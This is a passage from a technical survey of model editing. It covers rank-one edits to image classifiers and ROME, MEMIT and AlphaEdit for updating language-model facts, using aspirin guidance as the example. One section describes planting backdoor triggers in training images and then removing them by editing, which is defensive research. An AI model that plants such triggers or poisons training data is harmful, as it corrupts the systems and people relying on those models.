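| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
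| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |

The common key now barely changes, but the rare key (0, 1), which was safe before, changes a lot. The formula minimises the total error over all stored keys, and a key that appears once has little effect on that total. An edited medical classifier could keep its accuracy on common images and get worse at recognising a rare disease.

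In real networks, a layer also applies other operations after the multiplication, so the formula for Λ is no longer exact. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k and search for the best Λ in small steps.

### Snowy roads and false iPods

To edit a classifier, Santurkar and colleagues need a pair of pictures, such as a car with ordinary wheels and the same car with wooden ones. They change the layer so that the keys from the wooden wheels produce the values from the ordinary wheels. The edit doesn't use the picture's class label.

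They first tried to make a VGG-16 network recognise vehicles on snowy roads. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took one picture of a police van, replaced the road with snow texture by hand, and edited the network's weights to map the snow to the road. They then tested the network on real photographs of seven other classes, such as fire trucks and school buses, with about 20 photographs per class but only nine of traffic lights. The edit reduced errors in several of these classes, even though its only example was a police van. *Fine-tuning* on the same picture, which means training the existing model further, did not help.

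An edit that treats snow as road might make a classifier worse at recognising skiing. On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% (19 mistakes) to 91.05% (22 mistakes). The drop is small, but 246 images spread over many classes are too few to show whether accuracy fell sharply for any one class. Santurkar and colleagues warn against this edit if the model has to recognise classes for which snow is essential.

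Their second test removed a spurious association from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP classifies a mug or vase as an iPod if it has a piece of paper with the word "iPod" stuck to it, but not if the paper is blank. Using one picture, the researchers mapped the word to a blank area, which corrected every such error in their photographs of six kinds of household objects. Fine-tuning several layers corrected most of the errors, but the model then associated the word with "teapot", the label of the training picture, and recognised fewer real iPods.

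### How few examples an edit needs

The researchers also ran a larger test with artificial changes. One program located a concept such as a wheel or a road in existing photographs, and another changed its texture, for example to wood, snow or graffiti. They used only pictures that the classifier had recognised before the change, and measured

errors corrected = (N_before − N_after) / N_before

where N is the number of altered pictures the model gets wrong before or after the edit. If the wooden texture causes 40 mistakes and 30 remain after the edit, the score is 25%. If the edit raises the number to 50, the score is −25%.

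Editing with three pairs of pictures from a single class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same pictures helped the class they came from but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. Using three or ten pairs instead of one improved editing for all classes, but improved fine-tuning only for the class in the examples.

Without the restriction to rank one, the edit corrected far fewer errors, even in the class used for the examples. Santurkar and colleagues think an unrestricted edit overfits the few pictures it is given. They also found that matching the two pictures everywhere worked better than matching them only at the wheel, perhaps because including the unchanged areas helps preserve what the layer already does there.

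The edits relied on more data than the small number of examples. The researchers calculated C from the whole test set, which requires many images but no labels. In the larger test, they also chose the layer and the other settings using 30% of the altered pictures, including pictures from other classes. The snow and iPod edits used settings that had worked well in the larger test.

They rejected any setting that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, this limit allows 125 additional mistakes. Each class has about 50 images, so an edit could in principle misclassify every image in two classes and still pass.

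Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, tested for another side effect, lower accuracy on blurred or otherwise degraded images. They applied several editing methods to the same kinds of task, and every method tended to reduce this accuracy, even on images unrelated to the edit. The size of the loss depended on the method and the layer. The researchers reduced the loss by fine-tuning one layer and then moving only part of the way from the old weights to the new ones. In the two-input example, moving halfway would halve both the side effect and the intended change, but Brown and colleagues report that their networks remained highly effective at the new task.

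### Fossils in ten labelled images

Experts who have very few labelled images have the most to gain from a method like this. In *Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing*, Panigrahi, Manzuk and colleagues (2023) wanted to outline archaeocyathids, extinct reef-building sponges, in photographs of slices through a rock. Stacking the outlines gives a 3D model of the fossils. Labelling one image takes an expert about two hours, so labelling a full stack of more than 3,000 would take over 6,000 hours. The researchers labelled ten images and used six for training.

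The trained network sometimes mistook another fossil, calcimicrobe, for archaeocyathids. To confirm this, the researchers painted over every archaeocyathid in an image with the colour of the surrounding red mud, and the network still outlined large areas of calcimicrobe. When they painted over everything except the archaeocyathids, the outlines improved considerably. They therefore applied Santurkar and colleagues' method, using one training image and a painted copy of it, to make the network treat everything except archaeocyathids as mud.

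The table shows averages over 215 archaeocyathids in the four images the researchers did not use for training. *Precision* is the share of an outlined area that belongs to the fossil, and *recall* is the share of the fossil that the outline covers. *Overlap* is the area shared by the outline and the fossil, divided by the total area they cover together.

| | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
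| Original network | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| After the best single-image edit | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The edit made the outlines more precise but less complete. Panigrahi and colleagues accept this because they would rather miss a few fossils than include extra material, which distorts measurements on the 3D model. A stricter cut-off for counting a pixel as fossil could have a similar effect, but they didn't compare the two. They also picked the best of six edits using the same four images, so 0.91 may be slightly too high.

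The precision figure also doesn't cover part of the fault they wanted to fix. They scored only the outline that best matched each real archaeocyathid. An outline drawn entirely around calcimicrobe matches no archaeocyathid, so it doesn't lower the score. The results therefore don't show how many such false fossils the edit removed.

The network outlined porous archaeocyathids much better than those filled with red mud, so the researchers tried a second edit to make it treat all of them as porous. None of the edited networks improved on the original. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the two textures differ too little, and conclude that editing may not work when different objects look very similar. A mud-filled fossil and the mud around it probably have similar keys, so an edit to one would also change the other, which would explain the failure.

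Making several edits in a row didn't help either. A network edited with three images in turn performed the same as one edited with only the third. When the researchers combined the mud edit with the porous-texture edit, the result again resembled whichever edit came last. The update formula predicts this when two edits use the same key, because the second replaces the value the first one stored. An expert making several corrections therefore can't assume that the earlier ones remain in effect.

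### Using attribution to choose the layer

Santurkar and colleagues found that editing worked better in later layers, and used the last layer for both the snow and iPod edits. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edited eight layers one at a time and found that the best layer varied with the dataset and the fault, so they choose the layer separately for each correction.

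Their method compares a picture that contains a misleading feature, x̃, with a cleaned copy, x. In each layer, it calculates how much every activation contributes to the difference between the network's outputs for the two pictures:

Mᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x̃)) × gᵢ

Here aᵢ is activation i, and gᵢ is the average rate at which the output changes with it as the picture gradually changes from x̃ to x. This is a form of *attribution*, like the heat maps in the previous section. In every layer the contributions add up to the same total, f(x) − f(x̃), so the totals can't identify the best layer. The method instead calculates

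score = ‖M(C⁻¹k)ᵀ‖

where M is the list of contributions and C⁻¹k is the direction of a rank-one edit in that layer. The bars mean squaring all the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. Suppose the outputs differ by 4. One layer might contain this as a single contribution of 4, and another as +10 and −6. The sizes of these lists are 4 and about 11.7, so the second layer gets the higher score if C⁻¹k is equally long in both.

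The method edits the layer with the highest score, then recalculates the scores and may choose another layer. It stops when the outputs for the two pictures are close enough or when the network has lost more accuracy than the user allows. Yang and colleagues compared the method's first choice with the results of editing every layer separately. Based on the percentages they report, the first choice was the best layer in 9 of 12 networks.

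*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) instead trains a second network to select a small set of weights to change. It reports that users can adjust the balance between generality and specificity.

### Planted triggers and spurious patches

A *planted trigger* is a pattern that an attacker adds to some training images while changing their labels to a chosen class. The network learns to predict that class whenever the pattern appears. Yang and colleagues added a browser logo to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and to 0.1% of those in ImageNet. The table gives overall accuracy, then the share of attacks that still succeed.

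| Correction | Image pairs or clean images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67 / 99.94% | 69.05 / 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83 / 73.07% | 65.95 / 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 / 13.22% | 68.42 / 21.86% |
| Edit to the last layer | 1 | 92.93 / 2.57% | 67.87 / 3.01% |
| Edit to chosen layers | 1 | 93.65 / 1.34% | 66.77 / 1.61% |
| Edit to chosen layers | 20 | 93.61 / 0.26% | 68.84 / 0.12% |

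Most of the improvement comes from the rank-one edit itself, and choosing the layer adds a little. On ImageNet with a single pair, choosing the layer also lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points, or about 550 of the 50,000 test images. With 20 pairs, this extra drop almost disappeared.

The correction also worked for other logo positions. In a network trained with the logo in several places, an edit based on one image with the logo at the bottom right reduced the attack success rate there from 99.7% to 6.4%. In the three other positions tested, at most 9.5% of attacks still succeeded.

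To test edits on spurious features, Yang and colleagues added the logo to about half of the training images in one class without changing any labels. The CIFAR-10 network was then 5.6 points more accurate on images of that class with the logo than on those without it. An edit with one pair reduced this gap to 1.9 points, and 20 pairs reduced it to 0.1. Projecting out the artefact direction, the method from the previous section, also nearly closed the gap, but accuracy on clean images of the class fell from 94.4% to 16.9%. On ImageNet, one pair reduced the gap from 10.4 to 4.2 points. Each ImageNet class has only about 50 test images, so a single image changes the accuracy by about two points.

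The researchers also edited a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to associate coloured patches with benign lesions. They covered the patches in ten images with skin from elsewhere in the same image. Before the edit, the network was right on 87.5% of images with patches but only 61.5% of those without. Afterwards, those figures were 62.5% and 61.0%. The edit removed the advantage from the patches but didn't make the network better at judging lesions. The results don't cover malignant lesions with a patch, where relying on the patch could lead the network to miss a cancer.

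In the Waterbirds dataset, backgrounds mislead the classifier about the type of bird. Editing the classifier with ten cleaned images raised its accuracy on the worst group from 62.9% to 69.2% and barely changed its overall accuracy.

### When one example is enough

The single-pair results show that one example can be enough to specify a correction if the misleading feature looks much the same every time and the network already responds correctly without it. A planted logo meets both conditions. Real artefacts vary more, and the researchers used ten cleaned images for both the skin lesions and the birds.

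Besides the one pair, the method needs many images to calculate C, and it repeatedly checks accuracy on labelled images to decide whether to continue. A hospital that has kept its training data can do this, but someone with only the network and one picture couldn't follow the same procedure.

Someone also has to notice the fault and make a copy of the picture with only the artefact removed. Yang and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require anyone to mark the artefact's exact pixels. But if the copy also loses a real sign of disease, the edit will teach the network to ignore that sign too.

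Yang and colleagues argue that their edits preserve what the network has learned, because the misleading feature appeared in the training data and so its key lies within the range of keys that C describes. This removes one source of error, but overlap between keys remains. In the two-input example, the edited key was among the stored keys, and the edit still changed the outputs for both of the others.

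## Replacing an outdated fact in a language model

The rank-one edit that makes a classifier treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones can also change a language model's answer about a city or a drug. A language model picks up facts because they help it predict the next piece of a text. When those facts change, its weights still hold the old versions. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) compiled 16,501 questions from systematic reviews of medical research, including 512 on points where the consensus had changed. All eight language models tested relied on outdated knowledge.

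### What changes when a recommendation changes

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel of volunteer experts, issues graded recommendations on preventive care, including one on low-dose aspirin for people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. Aspirin makes both slightly less likely but also causes bleeding. The USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) recommended that people aged 50 to 59 start taking it if they had at least a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) replaced that advice. The table compares the two recommendations for people with this level of cardiovascular risk and no increased risk of bleeding.

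| Question | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Start aspirin at 45? | Not enough evidence | Individual decision |
| Start at 55? | Yes | Individual decision |
| Start at 65? | Individual decision | No |
| Start at 75? | Not enough evidence | No |
| Usual dose? | 81 mg a day | 81 mg a day |
| Does aspirin reduce colorectal cancer? | Yes, after 5 to 10 years of use | Not enough evidence |

The advice became less favourable for people in their fifties and sixties, but aspirin became an option for people in their forties. A model that had learned only that the panel no longer recommends aspirin would give the wrong answer for people aged 45 or 55. The edit should leave the dose unchanged, so a model that gave a different dose afterwards would fail on specificity.

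Neither version of the rule covers patients who have already had a heart attack or stroke. Doctors widely prescribe aspirin to these patients to prevent another one, and a careless edit could lead a model to generate advice that they stop taking it.

The advice is also different for people who already take aspirin. The USPSTF tells them not to stop without consulting their clinician. At 65, someone who qualified in their forties will typically have a higher cardiovascular risk than someone who has just qualified, and so may gain more from continuing than the other person would from starting. The panel's modelling suggests that around 75 may be a reasonable age to consider stopping.

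The reasoning behind the rule changed too. In 2016, part of the expected benefit was that aspirin would reduce colorectal cancer, which requires taking it daily for at least five to ten years. The panel therefore limited its recommendation to people who could expect to live another ten years and were willing to take aspirin for that long. By 2022, newer data had weakened the evidence for this benefit. In one large study, women who took aspirin had fewer colorectal cancers after 17.5 years, but the effect did not persist between 17.5 and 26 years. In a trial of older adults, more people died of colorectal cancer in the aspirin group. The 2022 summary no longer includes the two ten-year conditions. A model could output the correct new age limits and still give a patient the old claim that aspirin protects against colorectal cancer.

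The old rule is also still the right answer when someone asks what the panel advised in 2016. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), language models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on earlier versions of medical guidelines as on current ones. When the panel published its new advice, two American heart associations still allowed doctors to consider aspirin for selected people up to the age of 70. A correct edit therefore has to specify who gave the advice and when.

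### How ROME locates and rewrites a fact

The first widely used methods for editing facts worked with much simpler statements. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". It changes a fact by replacing the object.

ROME relies on how a language model processes text. The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer updates these lists using *attention*, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an *MLP*, which works on each token's list separately.

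To find where the model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which usually makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved activations for one token at one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

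In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activations of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

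ROME then applies the rank-one formula from the previous section to one of these MLPs. The key is the list of numbers that enters the MLP's second weight matrix at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. To find the value, ROME searches for an output that makes the new answer as probable as possible. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues a phrase such as "The Space Needle is a", so that editing the building's location doesn't change what kind of thing the model says it is. On a standard set of facts, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%.

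The aspirin example shows the limits of this design. A language model processes each token using only that token and the text before it, so if a sentence begins with "Aspirin", the edited layer's output for that word is the same whether the sentence goes on to discuss a healthy 65-year-old, a patient recovering from a heart attack or someone with a headache. Later layers have to determine which of these cases the new advice applies to. An editor could choose a narrower subject, such as "starting aspirin at 65", but would then need separate edits for other ages and perhaps for other wordings.

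### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the success of an edit does not depend on whether it targets the layer where tracing finds the fact, even though that layer seems the natural one to edit.

This is consistent with the tracing results. Tracing shows which activations matter when the model produces the old answer, but an edit only has to make the new answer the most likely one. Since every layer adds to the same list of numbers, a large enough change in one layer can outweigh another layer's contribution. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

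A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The old association may remain elsewhere in the network, and a differently worded question could make the model give the old answer.

### Editing thousands of facts with MEMIT and AlphaEdit

A medical model needs many corrections. MEMIT (Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer), a 2023 successor to ROME, spreads changes over several layers. It can edit up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

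ROME forces the edited key to produce exactly the new value. MEMIT instead looks for a compromise between new and existing facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its change to a weight matrix W as

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ contains keys for knowledge the editor wants to keep. Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so editors usually estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia.

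The two-input layer from the previous section shows how the compromise works. It passes every key through unchanged, and the editor wants (1, 0) to produce (0, 1). If K₀ contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each, the formula weights the old and new facts equally, so the output for (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5). If K₀ contains (1, 0) nine times, the output is (0.9, 0.1), so the edit has almost no effect. Editors can give the new facts more weight, but this damages the old ones more. The damage accumulates over many rounds of editing, until the model forgets facts and can no longer write coherent sentences.

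AlphaEdit avoids the compromise by restricting changes to directions that the protected keys don't use. Suppose a layer has three inputs, and the third is zero in every protected key. An edit that responds only to the third input can't affect any of them. If the new key is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the edit can still work, because it can respond to the 0.8. In general, the method calculates a matrix P that removes every direction the protected keys use, and replaces Δ with ΔP:

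(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer's outputs for the protected keys therefore stay the same. AlphaEdit also adds a penalty for disturbing facts from earlier edits.

Because of this restriction, the edit can't change the output for a new key such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), which lies entirely within the directions that the protected keys use. In real networks almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat directions that the protected keys barely use as free. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only knowledge that the Wikipedia sample represents.

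The table shows their results for Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, after 2,000 edits in sequence. The edits come from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements.

| | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did much better than the older methods, but specificity still fell by more than 21 points. Keeping one layer's outputs the same for a sample of keys evidently doesn't protect all the neighbouring facts in this test.

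### Why the early scores were too high

By 2025, many papers reported success rates close to 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits succeed as often in ordinary use. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct the answers a model had got wrong. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the average success rate was about 96% on the usual tests, but 39% when the researchers scored the edited models like any other question-answering system.

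The usual tests were easier in four ways. They used the exact wording of the question from the edit, with no instructions before it. They also used *teacher forcing*, which means giving the model the correct preceding tokens before it predicts each new one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with the wrong first name, it still gets "Wilhelm" as the context for its next prediction. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer and gave partial credit for each matching token.

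Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time, using Llama 3 and 3,000 of their questions. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits in extra modules.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
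| With instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

For ROME, the largest drop comes from letting the model finish its answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, added something irrelevant or contradicted it. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test would have stopped after "April 1st" and counted the answer as correct. In medicine, the part of the answer this test ignores may contain the age limit or the exception.

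The researchers then made 1,000 edits, one after another. The next table again shows results for Llama 3, and every column uses the strict test. Specificity here measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

| Method | Efficacy after one edit | Efficacy after 1,000 edits | Specificity after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
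| MEMIT | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Models edited with ROME and MEMIT lost nearly everything, including the edits. GRACE preserved unrelated answers perfectly, but its edits rarely worked. Across all three models and every method, efficacy after 1,000 edits averaged 9.3%.

MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method reached 30% at any batch size tested on Llama 3. Batching doesn't fully solve the problem, because guidelines keep changing. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20, the first batch initially worked well but deteriorated sharply as they added the others.

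These results come from fairly small models and don't include AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit was designed for long runs of edits, and its protection for earlier edits addresses the collapse. However, the 98.9% on CounterFact can't be compared with figures from the strict test, and protecting old keys doesn't obviously solve the separate problem of rambling or self-contradictory answers.

### Consequences that an edit misses

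Even a strict test of the edited question doesn't check whether the model has also updated what follows from the new fact. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of logical consequences, and most existing editing methods did poorly. If an edit moved the Space Needle to Paris, a ripple effect would be that the model names France as its country. For the aspirin edit, it would be that the model drops the claim about colorectal cancer.

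Questions with several steps are hard for a related reason. Suppose someone asks whether a healthy 62-year-old should start taking the common headache remedy that also thins the blood. The model has to identify the drug as aspirin and then apply the new rule. But ROME attaches the new answer to the key for the word "aspirin", which isn't in the question. The model may not produce that key, and would then answer from the old association.

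It can also be unclear how much the rest of the model's answers should change, because that depends on the evidence for the new answer, which an editing request doesn't include. For example, the USPSTF concluded that the evidence on whether aspirin affects colorectal cancer is inadequate, not that aspirin has no effect. A model should therefore become less confident in the old claim without adopting the opposite one. ROME's search makes the new answer as probable as possible, whether the evidence for it is conclusive or weak.

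Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that model editing lacks an account of rational belief revision. Without one, nobody can write a complete answer key for a ripple test. For example, the panel's statement doesn't settle whether a model that learns about the colorectal cancer data should also become less confident that aspirin prevents other cancers, and two careful doctors might disagree. Ripple tests work best on facts like the Space Needle's location, where the consequences follow by logic alone.

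Editing can also target a model's judgments rather than a single fact. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, used AlphaEdit to make a model with 8 billion weights score business proposals more like each of nine experts. The share of scores that exactly matched the expert's rose from 17.9% to 27.9%. The edits that produced this result contained only information about each expert's background. When the researchers added the expert's stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one.

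Fine-tuning did better than AlphaEdit for four of the experts, by up to 26 points. AlphaEdit did better for the other five, by at most 5 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't put all of their judgement into rules, and that criteria written after the scoring may partly be rationalisations. The new aspirin advice also requires judgement for people aged 40 to 59, because doctors and patients must decide by weighing the risk of a heart attack against the risk of bleeding.

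### Training on text about the new rule

A longer text can include conditions and reasons that a subject, relation and object leave out. In *synthetic-document training*, a language model writes many documents that present the new fact as established, and developers train the target model further on them. For aspirin, the documents could be patient leaflets, exam questions and letters between doctors. They could explain the difference between starting and continuing aspirin at 65, repeat the unchanged dose, or describe why the panel withdrew the cancer rationale. The developers still have to decide which consequences to include, but they don't have to express the rule in a single sentence.

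The form of the training text affects how well a model learns an update. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) turned the same changes in cancer guidelines into four kinds of training question and gave each kind the same training budget. Their analysis favours extended matching questions, a common format in medical exams in which students match several cases to one list of answers. This format provided more contrasts between similar cases and changed the model's internal representations less.

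That result makes sense for a rule like the one about aspirin. Questions about otherwise identical patients aged 45, 55, 65 and 75 would show where the advice changes, whereas a single sentence about 65-year-olds would not specify which other ages the advice applies to.

Further training can also damage other knowledge. In tests by Yang and colleagues, fine-tuning kept more of its 1,000 edits than any other method, averaging 40.5% across the three models, but the models lost most of their answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained on one short answer at a time, so their results don't show how well training on varied documents would work.

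### Leaving the weights alone

A simpler approach is to give the model the current guideline together with the question. In *retrieval*, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The weights don't change, so one update can't damage another, and deleting a document undoes the correction completely. The document can include every exception, its date and the organisation that issued it. A collection can also keep both the 2016 and 2022 advice for anyone who asks about the history.

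This works only if the model uses the text correctly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. Each model received the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and had to produce the current recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer reflected the change, whether it was clinically correct and whether it included the whole revision. The table gives results for five models. MedGemma is specialised for medicine, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the 14.

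| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Models nearly always detected that something had changed but often applied only part of the revision. Larger models in the same family gave better answers overall, but the gap between detecting a change and applying all of it did not narrow significantly.

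Old advice was a fairly small part of the problem. Of Qwen3-4B's answers, 5.9% retained outdated content and 4.5% mixed old and new. Together, these account for at most about 10 of the 41.5 points by which the model fell short of applying every revision in full. More often, the model left out a detail or an important condition, gave the wrong strength of recommendation, or described the wrong group of patients.

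The researchers also told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over the earlier advice. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The instruction had little effect on the share of answers that included the whole revision, which was 59.3%.

The 5.9% figure comes closest in the study to measuring how often old knowledge overrides supplied text, but it doesn't isolate what the model learned in training. The old recommendation was also in the input, so the model could have copied it from there. A real retrieval system might supply only the new guideline, which would prevent such copying but leave any outdated knowledge in the weights.

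Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers and found that 144 didn't include the whole revision. Of these, 61 were clinically incorrect and 83 were incomplete but still acceptable. The clinicians judged 52.0% of the 300 answers to be complete, slightly less than GPT-5's 57.3%. GPT-5 had also extracted and checked the recommendations used in the test, but a second model that regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers found nearly the same gap.

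The aspirin revision combined several kinds of change that led to outdated answers. The panel's 2022 advice weakened the recommendation for people in their fifties, gave people in their forties a new option and withdrew the option for people in their sixties. Outdated content appeared in 10.7% of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6% when it had been extended to more people and 9.2% when it had been limited to fewer, compared with 3.0% for entirely new recommendations. Longer recommendations were also harder to apply in full.

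Zeng and colleagues didn't test supplied text against edited weights, and their scores can't be compared directly with those from the strict editing test, which used short factual questions. Retrieval's clearest advantage appears as updates accumulate. After 1,000 edits, most of the methods in the editing test had ruined the model, whereas adding a thousand documents to a collection doesn't change the weights.

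Retrieval depends on finding the right document, however, and Zeng and colleagues gave it to the model directly. A real system has to pick the right guideline from many similar ones and work out which version applies to the patient. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work on changing guidelines in which letting models search for information helped only somewhat. If the search finds nothing, the model answers from its weights, which may still contain the 2016 advice.

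Some methods combine editing and retrieval. *MedREK* (2025) leaves a medical model's weights unchanged and stores corrections separately. A small network matches each question to a stored correction, which another component turns into a prompt for the model. The matching must be neither too strict nor too loose. GRACE also stores its edits outside the original weights, and in tests by Yang and colleagues its score fell from 99.8% to 41.2% when instructions came before the question. A system that matches too loosely would apply the advice for healthy 65-year-olds to a patient who takes aspirin because of a heart attack.

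## Letting a person choose among features the machine has found

An expert who wants to change how a language model treats a biography or a medical note first has to know which features the model uses. A concept bottleneck shows this only for concepts that someone listed before training. A *sparse autoencoder* instead splits a network's activations into many features, few of them active at once, and people try to name the features afterwards. The expert can then decide which ones the model should keep using.

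### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations x at one point in a network as

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations and stands for one feature. The number fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Researchers train the autoencoder on activations from a large amount of text, so that it minimises

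‖ε(x)‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises errors in reproducing the activations. The second penalises total feature activity, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the activations exactly by using the first direction at strength 1.2 and the second at 1.6, for a total activity of 2.8, or by using the third alone at strength 2.0. The penalty favours the second solution, so a combination that occurs often tends to get its own feature. An autoencoder can therefore have many more features than the layer has numbers; Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many.

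The penalty also weakens the features it keeps. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for the third direction is 1.9 instead of 2.0. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

A new feature has no name, so a person labels it by reading the passages in which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Marks and colleagues also looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched a feature off. One group of features, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. In their study, crowdworkers rated features as significantly more understandable than *neurons*, the individual numbers in the network's activations.

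Nobody can read passages for tens of thousands of features, so researchers often have a language model write the labels. A second language model can test a label by using it to predict whether the feature will be active in new text.

### SHIFT: switching off what a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues used these features to correct a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. No amount of such data could show the classifier that it should judge the profession. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

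1. List the features that most influence the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person judge whether each one is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones by setting their activity to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the original data with those features still off.

The first step measures how much the loss changes when a feature disappears:

effect = m(x with the feature at 0) − m(x)

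Here m is −log of the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. If removing the feature lowers that probability from 90% to 60%, m rises from 0.11 to 0.51, an effect of about 0.41. Rerunning the network for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from the rate at which m changes with each feature's activity.

The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The first step produced 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant and switched them off, without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

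They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of all four groups. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
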